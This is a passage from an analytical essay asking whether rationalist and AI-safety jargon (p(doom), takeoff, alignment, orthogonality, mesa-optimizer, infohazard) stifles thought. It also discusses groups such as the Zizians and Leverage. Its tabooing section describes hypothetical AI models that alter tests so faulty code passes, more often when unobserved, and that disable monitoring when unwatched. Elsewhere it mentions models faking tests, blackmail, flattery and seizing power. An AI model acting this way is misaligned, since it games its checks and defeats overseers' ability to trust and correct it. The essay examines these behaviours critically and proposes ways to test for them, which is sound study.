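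The belief also seems to have come before the word. By Brennan's account, researchers already thought that mental processes could jump between people when they started calling those processes demons. Doubters had practical reasons to be careful. Many lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and foreign staff's visas depended on their jobs. When one new arrival heard screams and hysterical crying through the walls, he was assured that these were standard outcomes of the psychology programme. That reply used only ordinary words, but it discouraged questions more than most jargon could have.

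### Beliefs or words

Many academics who study abusive groups treat the groups' beliefs as secondary and attribute the real control to threats, isolation and the leader's manipulation. Most of Brennan's interviewees stressed that this wasn't true of their groups. They said isolation made things worse, but the core problem was what people believed.

For the Zizians, the belief came from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed a version called functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses a general strategy instead of judging each choice separately. One reason to do this is that other people may treat you differently depending on what they expect you to do. As Mojave explains, the Zizians concluded that it is never right to surrender, because a strategy of giving in to threats invites them. Their phrases for this included "nosell" and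 "collapse the timeline".

The reasoning works in some cases. A shopkeeper who never pays protection money may deter a gang looking for easy victims. But a city won't stop issuing parking tickets because one motorist refuses to accept them, and Mojave complains that the group ignored such differences in power.

Brennan thinks the Zizians' violence followed directly from this belief, but admits that anything an outsider says about them is speculative. If Brennan is right, the jargon contributed little to the violence. "Always fight back, however strong the other side is, so that nobody will think it worth threatening you" is just as dangerous in plain English, and people have fought feuds on that principle without any decision theory. The jargon also hadn't stopped the Zizians from thinking about the principle. Brennan says they argued for their version seriously and coherently long before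 the violence began.

The man accused of murdering Lind seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. If so, no leader controlled his home or his friends, and any influence she had on him came through her writing, which gives the critics some support. But the blog contained arguments as well as vocabulary, and nobody has separated their effects.

The accounts of Brennan's interviewees also call for some caution. There were only ten interviewees, including Brennan's former partners and former clients, and people who pride themselves on acting on ideas may prefer to blame an idea. They might also be especially unlikely to notice how a word had influenced them. Their testimony is evidence against language being the main cause, but it doesn't rule out language as a contributing cause.

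Members were more informative about how they had spent their days. One person from a troubled group recalled "tense ten-hour conversations" about whether taking the last chip showed an intention to let down their comrades. People from a healthier rationalist household, Benton House, remembered learning to drive and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Brennan concludes that groups went wrong when they talked endlessly about their own members' psychology and did better when they had something to build or publish.

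Leverage's research groups shared a vocabulary, theory, founder and housing. Those with practical aims, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while those that spent ten hours at a time on Connection Theory had a reputation for being cultish even inside the organisation. If knowing the words were enough to damage people's judgement, the cryptocurrency team should have suffered too. The comparison is rough, though, because the groups differed in other ways. The troubled groups used the words far more, and Leverage moved people who fitted in badly from one group to another instead of dismissing them.

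Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, is a similar case. Its members shared a set of ideas taken partly from a role-playing game, and its leader taught that every human choice had a hidden selfish motive. One member said the group's worst harm was that teaching, which can be stated without special vocabulary. Another member said he still treasured the beautiful experiences he had at the camp when the leader was away.

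### What the groups borrowed

Most of the terms that caused trouble were the groups' own. Ziz supplied "single good" and the special meaning of "vampire", and Leverage "Connection Theory", "charting" and "belief reporting". None of the six alignment terms introduced earlier plays a significant part in Mojave's or Brennan's account. Mojave refers to "good" and "nongood" as "alignments", but in a sense closer to Dungeons & Dragons than to machine learning. Early on, Leverage's researchers mostly ruled out working on AI, because they thought nobody could do it safely.

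The Zizians borrowed more from AI safety. Besides decision theory, they took the word "singleton", meaning a single agent that controls the world, and they warned of an unjust singleton in a pamphlet they prepared for the 2019 protest. Mojave says Ziz was particularly interested in recruiting people who worked on AI risk.

Both groups also came out of a community that admires "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even when that involves breaking rules. These are close to god terms in Weaver's sense. Someone who backs away from a repugnant conclusion can look timid by both standards, though backing away may be sensible. Brennan defends both ideals, pointing out that they helped rationalists judge the COVID-19 pandemic correctly while others were saying that masks didn't work, but considers them dangerous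 in combination.

An interviewee who knew the Zizians said the stakes of a possible AI catastrophe gave them "a story in which they matter", so that a quarrel about the dishes could seem as momentous as a gunfight with the police. Mike Blume of Benton House had absorbed the same story. He was depressed and unemployed when he arrived, and on tired mornings he told himself that the "lightcone" (rationalist jargon for the entire future of the observable universe) depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He did both and became less depressed. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

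## Six alignment terms tested

Most of the words that caused trouble in the splinter groups were the groups' own, so a critic needs separate evidence about research terms such as "alignment" and "takeoff". Such evidence is plentiful because people who use these terms argue about them in public. LessWrong's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* collects posts about the forum's vocabulary, which readers can vote up or down. The top post, a complaint about "slow takeoff", has 223 points, and the next, an attack on the current use of "alignment", has 176.

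Four questions make Lifton's conditions easier to apply to such arguments. Does the term have a definition? Can people use it to state the opposite view? Do users change it when it causes confusion? Does anyone suffer for saying the same thing in other words? "Bourgeois mentality", as Hu Wei-han's study group used it, did badly on all four.

A public archive can show that some people disagreed, but not that everybody felt free to. It leaves out anyone who kept quiet.

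### P(doom)

In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2023), Isaac King, a LessWrong user who takes the risk from AI seriously, asked other people worried about AI to stop using the term. His first complaint is that nobody knows which probability it refers to. It could be the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, or within two hundred, or the chance of disaster if somebody builds superintelligence. People can disagree about these for different reasons. One estimate may depend on whether language models can ever reach human ability, and another on how hard a superintelligence would be to align.

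The ambiguity is large enough for one person to give very different answers honestly. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years, and another 5% chance that people will survive that period but permanently lose control of their future. For the rest of the century she adds 8% for extinction and 12% for loss of control. Her estimates then look like this:

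| What counts as doom | Within ten years | This century |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 5% | 13% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | 10% | 30% |

She can truthfully give her p(doom) as either 5% or 30%. If she also thinks that all these disasters require superintelligence, and that there is a 60% chance anyone will build it this century, her p(doom) given superintelligence is 50% (0.30 divided by 0.60). A journalist who compared her 5% with a colleague's 30% might report a sixfold disagreement between two people who agree on all the underlying probabilities.

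The term can also hide a real disagreement. A commenter on King's post imagined Alice, who says 90%, and Bob, who says 5%. Both expect AI to take control away from humanity, but Bob counts only extinction as doom and thinks the loss of control is worth accepting. Alice hears "5%" and assumes he expects people to stay in charge, so they never discuss whether losing control is acceptable, which is what they disagree about.

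Even a well-specified estimate may be very rough. One reader argued that if these figures are right only to within a factor of ten, 10% could mean almost anything. Another replied that the factor of ten should apply to the odds, which turns 10% into a range from about 1% to 50%. This is a better way to calculate the range, though the result is still very wide.

King also thinks some people give a high p(doom) to show that they belong, while opponents treat any number as made up and use it to dismiss the speaker. As evidence that a low number might carry a social penalty, King recalls a post joking that it could get someone excluded from an effective altruist "cuddle pile", but could not find the post again. That isn't much evidence. Tyler, who seems to have coined the term, was a sceptic, and "my p(doom) is under 1%" is an ordinary sentence.

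King advises naming the event when talking to people who are comfortable with probability and saying "It's risky" to everyone else. One reader objected that people could reply that every technology is risky, and the speaker would then need probabilities anyway. That is probably right, but the speaker can give the probability of a specific event.

### Takeoff

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, used to think that a "slow takeoff" was one that took a long time. Many people using the phrase meant a smooth one, without sudden jumps. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), he complains that this confusion had wasted much of the forum's time for seven years.

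Arnold thinks Paul Christiano popularised the usage. A commenter on the post recalls Christiano's original test of whether the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. An economist would hardly call that slow, and neither would Bostrom, whose slow takeoff lasts decades or longer.

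A smooth takeoff may also arrive earlier. In one scenario, AI systems improve steadily from 2027, do much of the work of designing their successors by 2030, and far exceed human ability by 2032. In another, progress stalls until a crucial insight in 2036, and AI overtakes people within a week. The first takeoff is "slow" and the second "fast", but superintelligence arrives four years sooner in the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the stronger claim that if both kinds of progress are drawn on one graph, the line for the slow takeoff is higher throughout.

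A newcomer who hears "slow takeoff" may conclude that there is plenty of time. Arnold expected policymakers to make this mistake and offered to bet money on it, but he gave no example of one who had. A commenter on his post did say that people used the phrase to stand for a whole worldview, and that it had become a reason for optimism because it seemed to leave time to fix things.

Arnold preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and put the alternatives to a vote. Some readers thought none of them would work. One pointed out that smoothness and duration are separate. If the first AI able to transform the economy needed 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> computing operations and superintelligence needed 10<sup>34</sup>, progress could be perfectly smooth and still get from the first to the second in a year. Another noted that "slow" meant more than ten years to some people and more than six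 months to others, and suggested naming a start, an end and the time between them. That reader cared most about the time between senior officials realizing the technology's importance and AI systems becoming able to take over the world.

The group's leaders have little control over this vocabulary. Arnold helps run the website, but the terms he proposed years earlier, "smooth" and "sharp", didn't catch on. "Slow takeoff" survived partly because nobody had the power to change a word's meaning within hours, as a cadre at Hu's university could have done.

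### Alignment

In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer plex says that "alignment" used to mean building minds that would remain safe even if they became far more capable than people. Plex thinks this was a much harder goal than what the word means now, as AI companies increasingly use it for systems that do roughly what their users ask. Plex tentatively credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with coining the term around 2014, and so disagrees with Navaie about whose meaning is being defended.

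Plex gives practical reasons for the change. Companies already employ people who know how to improve a product's behaviour, they can test the results quickly, and better behaviour makes the product more useful. Funders can also judge an experiment more easily than a theory about a machine that doesn't exist. But experiments that work on a chatbot might not work on a superintelligence, which could recognise the test and fake the results. A serious failure might also leave nobody able to repeat the experiment.

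The two meanings can produce a bad argument that sounds sensible:

1. Tests show that this model is aligned.
2. An aligned superintelligence would be safe.
3. So a superintelligent version of this model would be safe.

"Aligned" describes a chatbot's observed behaviour in the first line and a guarantee about a much more powerful system in the second. Plex believes this confusion has given much of the field a false sense of security. If so, the word has closed off discussion by making people worry less about AI, the opposite of the effect most critics have in mind. But plex offers no survey or experiment to show how many researchers have made the mistake.

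Plex had written that a system isn't aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks other models' safeguards. Some readers thought this standard was impossible to meet. One commenter asked whether a well-meaning AI should refuse to write such code for operators who want it only to defend against it. The commenter also asked why today's methods would fail on more capable models, and another replied by asking why they would succeed. Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove their case before companies go ahead.

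Another commenter suggested the terms "local" and "asymptotic" alignment. A locally aligned system behaves well in the conditions its developers understand. If it is asymptotically aligned, they also have reason to expect it to keep behaving well as it does more and more work. Plex added a note at the top of the post agreeing that these terms were crisper and more cooperative, though less catchy. Lifton's Chinese interviewees did not describe anyone changing official terms in response to suggestions like this.

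People can also use the word "alignment" to argue against the whole project. *Don't call it AI alignment* argues that keeping humans in control matters much more than giving AI any particular values. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, even if it never went rogue, and that much alignment work brings that danger closer. Someone can say without contradiction that a system is aligned and still dangerous, and may well be right.

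"Alignment" comes close to being one of Weaver's god terms, because "aligned" sounds like "good". Making a machine pursue an aim and choosing the aim are separate problems, and a word that suggests approval of both makes it easy to forget the second. One forum user compared using one word for both to putting engine designers and satnav programmers in a single field called "Gud Car Studies". No one controls the definition, but the companies use the word so widely that individual critics have little hope of reversing the change in usage, and one commenter who had tried called the effort "pretty hopeless".

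### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives "orthogonality thesis" an exact meaning. He says that intelligence and final goals "can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

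Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong drive to become unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis gives no probabilities. It would still be true if 99 out of every 100 superintelligences that engineers might realistically build cared about people, because the other one is possible. A footnote in the paper makes the related point that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

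Bostrom also explains why the thesis doesn't depend on a particular view of morality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Even if he is irrational, he might be very good at arranging his life to suit this preference. Similarly, a machine might be a brilliant planner even if it lacked some other ability that a fully rational being needs to understand what is right.

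The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept this version of the thesis but object to how people use it. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reconstructs the usual argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes meaning between the two. An AI that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence like ours, but more of it, while the thesis concerns only the ability to pursue a given goal. A generally intelligent being can also ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, as people do, so the second premise may not apply to it.

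Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it exceeds people at almost everything. But Bostrom's paper had already given a reason to think it often wouldn't change them. An agent that wants paperclips above all can foresee that changing this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, which by its present standard is a reason not to change it. Similarly, a father might think carefully about a pill that would stop him loving his children, and decline it for their sake.

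The comparison works best for an agent with one clear, settled goal. Bostrom notes that people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. An AI with equally unclear goals might drift too, for better or worse, and neither side can settle by definition whether it would.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more directly, calling the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes a complete separation between intelligence and values. Living things learned to perceive and reason in order to survive, so what they learn depends on what they need. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values are separate in animals, but whether it holds for a machine depends on how closely training resembles evolution. Even if it does hold, a defender could accept that the scenario is unlikely without giving up Bostrom's claim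 about what is possible.

That defence is legitimate only if the defender keeps to the modest claim afterwards. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, accuses people of a "switcheroo", in which they show that hostile AI is possible and then talk as if they had shown it to be likely. Suppose someone asks whether a really intelligent machine wouldn't realise that killing people is wrong. Answering "No, because of the orthogonality thesis" seems to settle the question, but the thesis shows only that the machine needn't care. A proper answer would also cover what the machine's training is likely to make it care about. Using the name as proof meets the condition of closure, even though the proposition is clear and open to dispute.

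People do dispute the thesis. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Cannon brought the objection to LessWrong and invited its users to find mistakes. Another critic complained that many effective altruists treated the thesis as obvious. His doubts evidently didn't require him to leave the community, and he still gave AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

### Mesa-optimizer and other suggestive names

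In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), long before the term "mesa-optimizer" was coined, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues were fooling themselves with the names they gave their programs. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". His standard example is a programmer who calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND", taking for granted an ability the program has yet to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understood anything.

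In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. Researchers named tests after the skills they hoped to measure, and journalists then reported that computers were better than people at reading, when the programs had beaten people on one set of questions about short passages. AI has improved enormously since then, but test scores still need careful interpretation.

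In 2024 the alignment researcher Alex Turner applied McDermott's criticism to his own field. *Dreams of AI alignment* lists more than a dozen suspicious terms, including "agent", "utility", "power-seeking" and "mesa objective". Turner's best example is "reward". In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's behaviour, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers call the score a reward, and because people usually want rewards, they can easily assume that the model will want high scores too. It might, but the adjustment could equally have produced a model that likes solving puzzles, or one with habits but no wants.

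Turner went much further, saying that a lot of the case for accidental catastrophe amounted to "subtle word games". Turner estimated having wasted about 3,000 hours because of them, roughly a year and a half of full-time work. This is some of the best testimony the critics have, because Turner did the research and can name the words.

One commenter tested the larger claim on a well-known argument that an AI might learn to seek reward and eventually seize power to get it. Turner replied that the argument depended heavily on the word "reward", and that without it people would find it harder to justify singling out that goal. The commenter disagreed, and thought that replacing the word with a phrase meaning "whatever led to reinforcement in training" would leave the argument unchanged. The word had caused a dispute, but it had not stopped them from arguing about the right subject, which is how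 training shapes a model.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) chose the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to replace "optimization daemon", which they thought made a learned program sound too much like a person. Their strict definition requires a system to search and to store, explicitly and internally, the objective that guides its search. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. They also said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

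By this definition, humans may not be mesa-optimizers, although they were the paper's main example. Matthew Barnett pointed out in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that people seldom choose what to do by searching through plans and scoring them against an explicit objective. He also described a simple program that learns to find keys in a maze by following the wall until it sees one and then walking towards it. If the program kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful, it would have learned the wrong lesson without searching through plans.

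One of the 2019 paper's authors agreed that the term was too specific for the practical worry and said the paper would have benefited from a broader view. He admitted that he used it loosely, for any system whose goals differ from those it was trained on, though this was "strictly" wrong. Another commenter defended the narrower idea by comparing three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Bob works on it for a total of an hour a day, and Carol never plans it. Bob lives much as Carol does, but a prison governor should worry about him almost as much as about Alice. Likewise, an AI might be dangerous even if only a small part of its behaviour involved searching for ways to reach a bad goal.

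Hubinger redefined related terms in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, and readers objected to the new definitions too. One participant in the discussion of Turner's essay had chosen the username "mesaoptimizer" but no longer endorsed the term as a way of thinking about the problem.

Rephrasing has caused some social friction. Turner felt pushback when pointing out these mistakes, found it hard to correct friends without being a "blowhard", and had given up on talking to most people who had been in the community for more than about three years. A colleague who used the standard terms felt uncomfortable too, having to speak carefully around Turner for fear of looking like an idiot. That colleague suggested policing arguments instead of words. If a term has led somebody to a false conclusion, a critic should be able to restate the argument without it and show where it fails.

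Others replied that senior researchers, and people who had worked closely with real models, were confused much less often than newcomers. This is plausible, since someone who adjusts reward functions every week has many chances to notice that they don't hand the model treats. But the clearest version of this reply came from someone who was guessing from conversations, mostly with very junior people, and another participant suspected that some senior researchers had mistaken ideas that others then copied. If the reply is right, the words do most harm to students, who are also least able to challenge them.

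### Infohazard

Of the six terms, "infohazard" comes closest to what Lifton described, because it is about whether people may discuss something at all, while the other five are about AI. Under Bostrom's 2011 definition, someone who uses the word claims that spreading a piece of true information could cause harm. Nobody can check that claim without seeing the information, and the claim is itself a reason not to show it.

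There are good reasons to have such a concept. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sick baby. They left out the gene sequence, which they would normally have published, because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against the toxin. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. The scientists had withheld one specific thing and said why, and other experts were able to show that the reason no longer applied.

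Biologists have also argued about such decisions in public. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The following March, after reading revised versions, the board supported publishing both papers, one of them by 12 votes to 6. People still disagree about whether that was wise, but they know who made the recommendation and how the vote went.

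LessWrong's most famous case went differently. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people. It became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature whose glance could kill, because if its reasoning was right, just reading it could put someone in danger. Yudkowsky replied angrily and deleted the post.

He later explained that he hadn't thought the argument was sound, but that even a small chance of harm justified removing it because readers gained nothing from it. But readers could have gained an explanation of why the argument fails. An AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did before it was built, and an imagined threat from one possible AI can be set against opposite threats from others. The ban made it hard for frightened users to hear such answers on the forum where they had met the idea.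 It also made the argument famous elsewhere, where people could discuss it freely.

The deletion met the conditions of closure and ownership. The forum's founder alone decided that the idea was too dangerous to discuss, and users had no independent body to appeal to. But the rule covered only one website. Nobody lost a home over it, and anyone could read about the basilisk elsewhere.

Secrecy at work limits what people can discuss. In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2015 to 2017, published an account of her time there. She said that the institute had become very secretive and that researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on. She also said that people had discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, arguing that serious discussion could make it arrive sooner.

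The blog post is the more worrying example. Taylor doubted the prevailing view that the technology was coming soon, and discussing when a technology will arrive doesn't tell anyone how to build it. Open discussion was also the obvious way to find out whether the prevailing view was wrong. A rule meant to keep dangerous methods secret had therefore begun to protect from criticism a belief that was one of the main reasons for the rule.

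Taylor's account is one person's recollection, written about four years later, and others who were there disputed parts of it. But the secrecy isn't in doubt, because MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default, out of concern that publishing it might speed up dangerous AI. Two years later it said the main line of this research had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the work had been dangerous enough to hide, or whether criticism might have exposed its problems earlier.

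Questioners sometimes excuse people from answering before they have asked to be excused. One LessWrong user asked why another expected a very fast takeoff, and added that the answer might be "too infohazardous to discuss". The questioner was only being polite, but the remark gave the other person an honourable way to avoid defending their estimate.

A milder form of the norm leaves the decision to the person who has the idea. In *Random Developer's Shortform*, Random Developer asked LessWrong users who thought they knew how to reach superintelligence to consider whether posting about it would do more good than harm. The writer also noted that hobbyists had known about one technique since 2024, and that an improved version had allegedly appeared in a commercial model two years later. Keeping that technique off LessWrong would have made little difference.

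Bostrom himself warned in 2011 that making exceptions to norms of open inquiry could damage the norms, and he counted this as an information hazard too. The biological cases suggest how to limit the damage. Anyone who withholds information should say what kind of harm they fear, let a qualified outsider examine the information, and name the circumstances in which they would publish it. Navaie's disclosure procedure, with its reviewers and four levels, is closer to this than anything LessWrong had in 2010. When none of these safeguards exists, "It's an infohazard" can end a discussion as completely as "bourgeois mentality" did, even though it isn't backed by the threat of prison.

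### The terms against the conditions

| Term | Compression | Closure | Polarity | Ownership | Constriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(doom) | Yes, with no fixed definition | Possible, when people quote or dismiss a number instead of discussing the risk | Yes in "doom", though people can give a low number | No | Little evidence |
| Takeoff | Yes, with two meanings of "slow" | Possible, if "slow" reassures people | Slight | No | No |
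| Alignment | Yes, with a changing definition | Possible, when "aligned" stands in for "safe" | Yes, because "aligned" sounds like "good" | Partly, through the companies' influence on usage | No |
| Orthogonality thesis | Yes, with an exact definition | Only when people cite the name as proof | No | No | No |
| Mesa-optimizer | Yes, with a strict definition and looser use | Little evidence | Slight | No | Some social cost, by Turner's account |
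| Infohazard | Yes, with a broad definition | Yes, when nobody outside can review the decision | Yes, because it marks an idea as dangerous | Yes on LessWrong in 2010 and at MIRI, less so in biology | Partly at MIRI, by Taylor's account |

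## The rationalists' own rules against words that stop thought

Yudkowsky published several essays about words that stop thought in 2007 and 2008, years before anyone complained about "slow takeoff", and these essays became part of the Sequences. Defenders can therefore say that rationalists are an odd group to accuse of loading their language, since they teach newcomers to look for that fault.

### Stopsigns and applause lights

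Yudkowsky's *Semantic Stopsigns* begins with the question of why the universe exists. Some people answer "God!" and feel they have explained something, although the obvious next question, where God came from, is just as hard. Yudkowsky borrows Jonathan Wallace's suggestion that "God" works here as a traffic signal to stop thinking.

His second example is an acquaintance who answered every question about governing new technologies with "Liberal democracy!" If someone had proposed leaving the decisions to Coca-Cola, this man would have asked how well the company had handled similar problems. He never asked that about democracies, and he thought badly of anyone who did. Some readers found the example unfair, because no other system has a better record. They had a point, since someone who gives a short answer may have thought about it and be able to defend it.

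Yudkowsky warned readers not to use the new term "stopsign" as an all-purpose rebuttal. "No word is a stopsign of itself," he wrote, and he admitted that "intelligence" had once been one for him. He thought a word acted as a stopsign when someone failed to consider the next question. One reader thought refusing to consider it was a better test, because nobody has time to ask every question. By that test, someone who would rather think about ethics than about what came before the Big Bang hasn't hit a stopsign.

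A semantic stopsign is a fault in an answer, while Lifton's cliché is a feature of a controlled environment. One man stopped thinking when he answered "Liberal democracy!", but his friends could still discuss the problem. A student at Hu Wei-han's revolutionary university might have seen that "bourgeois mentality" explained nothing and still had good reason to keep quiet. Yudkowsky's advice would not have helped that student much, because it deals with closure and hardly at all with ownership or constriction.

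An "applause light" is a phrase that invites approval without conveying anything specific, like the sign that cues a studio audience to clap. It is close to Weaver's "god term". In *Applause Lights*, Yudkowsky recalls a speaker at a 2007 conference who wanted AI development to be "democratic" but couldn't say how such a project would settle conflicts between interest groups. Yudkowsky's test is to reverse the sentence. Hardly anyone would say "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI", so the usual version probably gives the audience no information unless details follow.

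The speaker, the futurist Jamais Cascio, wrote in the comments on *Applause Lights* that he had expected a semi-hostile response, not applause. He added that after saying "I don't know" he had called the question an important unsolved problem. Yudkowsky conceded that he had misremembered part of the exchange. Yudkowsky's main example of an applause light may therefore have been a man admitting what he didn't know, which usually helps a discussion.

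Yudkowsky ended the essay with a parody of an empty speech about AI. A later commenter noticed that the parody closely resembled an open letter that leaders of the field signed seven years afterwards. The commenter also noted that the letter had been a milestone for AI safety, so it is sometimes useful for many people to say an obvious thing together.

### Tabooing a word

Yudkowsky's remedy comes from the party game Taboo, in which a player must get a partner to say a word like "baseball" without using related words like "bat" or "pitch". In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), he imagines Albert, who says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry, who says it doesn't. When they stop using the word "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate and Barry says that nobody hears it, which shows that they didn't disagree about the tree.

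The method can also reveal disagreement. A group of futurists may all expect "artificial intelligence" within thirty years, but if they have to describe what they expect to see without using the term, they may find that they are predicting different things.

Tabooing a word also rules out synonyms and newly invented words, so speakers have to describe what someone would observe and what would cause it. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* says philosophers have a similar practice called "unpacking". RationalWiki criticises much of the forum's jargon, but its *Rationalist taboo* recommends the method, while noting that replacing "second law of thermodynamics" with a textbook's worth of explanation every time would be impractical.

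Suppose two engineers agree that "the model is misaligned", and a colleague asks them to say what they mean without "aligned", "safe", "goals", "values" or any similar word. The first says that when she asked the model to repair a faulty program, it changed the tests so that the broken program would pass. The second says that if the model ran the company's servers and thought nobody was watching, it would switch off the monitoring. They had agreed on a word while worrying about different things. Their claims, and two related ones, could be tested like this:

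| Claim without the word | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes the tests even when told not to | Give it 200 faulty programs and tell it to leave the tests alone | It leaves them alone every time |
| It does this more often when it expects nobody to check | For half the programs, say that an engineer will review every change | It changes the tests equally often in both halves |
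| It would switch off monitoring if it ran the servers unwatched | Let it run a realistic copy of the servers, with hidden records of what it does | It leaves the monitoring on |
| A much more capable model trained in the same way would take control from people | No direct test; train a series of stronger models and watch for a trend | Cheating and interference with monitoring become rarer, though this would not settle the matter |

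Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model changes the tests for 30 of the 100 programs it expects nobody to review and for 4 of the 100 it expects someone to review. Misunderstanding the instruction can't alone explain the difference, because the instruction was the same for both groups. If the figures were 30 and 29, misunderstanding would be a reasonable first guess, and the engineers might start by rewriting the instruction. "The model is misaligned" fits both results, so it doesn't help the engineers decide what to do.

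Tabooing the word shows that the last claim in the table depends on a theory connecting today's models with later ones. This doesn't refute the claim, but somebody then has to defend the theory. The original word also suggested that the cheating and the interference with monitoring have a common cause. The engineers could test that further claim by training the model not to cheat and seeing whether it still interfered.

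People can also misuse this method by treating a failure to define something on demand as proof that it isn't real. One LessWrong user described somebody who asks an opponent to explain the colour red, gets no good answer and announces that the experience of red is an illusion.

### Bensinger's norms and Yudkowsky's warning

In February 2023 Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, posted a list of ten norms for rationalist discussion. One was to use simple, concrete language and be willing to taboo a word, which means restating a claim without it. He imagined someone saying that psychedelic therapy was not "a very EA research area". Without "EA" (effective altruism), this might mean that the therapy isn't among the twenty most cost-effective ways to improve the future, or that donors would avoid it because the public associates psychedelics with recreational drug use.

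Several of Bensinger's other norms address Lifton's worry more directly. He wanted people to be able to point out an error in an argument for their own side without being suspected of disloyalty. He also wrote that nobody should answer an argument with threats or coercion. If people followed these two norms, constriction would be much less likely. He acknowledged that other rationalists might not agree with his list, and he told readers of the effective altruists' forum that a shorter, "more jargony" version was on LessWrong.

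In *Cultish Countercultishness*, Yudkowsky responds to the accusation that the rationalists are a cult. He argues that no sharp line separates cults from other groups. Traits such as distrust of outside criticism also occur in companies and political parties, and they reinforce one another, so any group with a cause it admires can become more like a cult. He advises looking at each trait separately. If a group deprives people of sleep or threatens to beat dissenters, that is reason enough not to join, whether or not anyone calls it a cult.

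Yudkowsky is scathing about people who reassure themselves by reading that cults use sleep deprivation and noticing that their own group doesn't. A rationalist later defended the community in much this way, by going through the first list of cult warning signs that came up on Google. Yudkowsky counted teaching people how to think as an added risk.

His essay is less convincing when he explains why people ask "This isn't a cult, is it?" He suspects they are mostly afraid of looking odd to their friends. Some probably are, but a worried newcomer might also have noticed something wrong, and it is easy to miss that if you attribute the question to the newcomer's psychology. He does say he welcomes people who are calmly cautious about what the group might become.

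### The exchange over "logical rudeness"

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a long criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and an analogy with evolution instead of evidence. The book's central claim is that training an AI by anything like present methods will give it motives alien to ours. But the critics find the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list in an online supplement, such as blackmail, flattery and cheating at coding, distinctly human.

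Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The critics reply that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could similarly be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

The critics want a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. Without such predictions, they say, nothing could show the theory to be wrong. They don't ask to see the superintelligence itself, which they consider unreasonable.

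In January 2026, a member reposted the article on the EA Forum, where it scored 108 points. One commenter replied in a single sentence that Yudkowsky had anticipated the insistence on empirical evidence, and linked to LessWrong's entry on "logical rudeness". According to LessWrong's *Logical Rudeness*, the philosopher Peter Suber coined the term for responses that let people avoid addressing a criticism. Yudkowsky extended it to other ways of wasting an opponent's effort. His example is someone who ignores all the fossils biologists have dug up and says only a videotape of evolution would be convincing.

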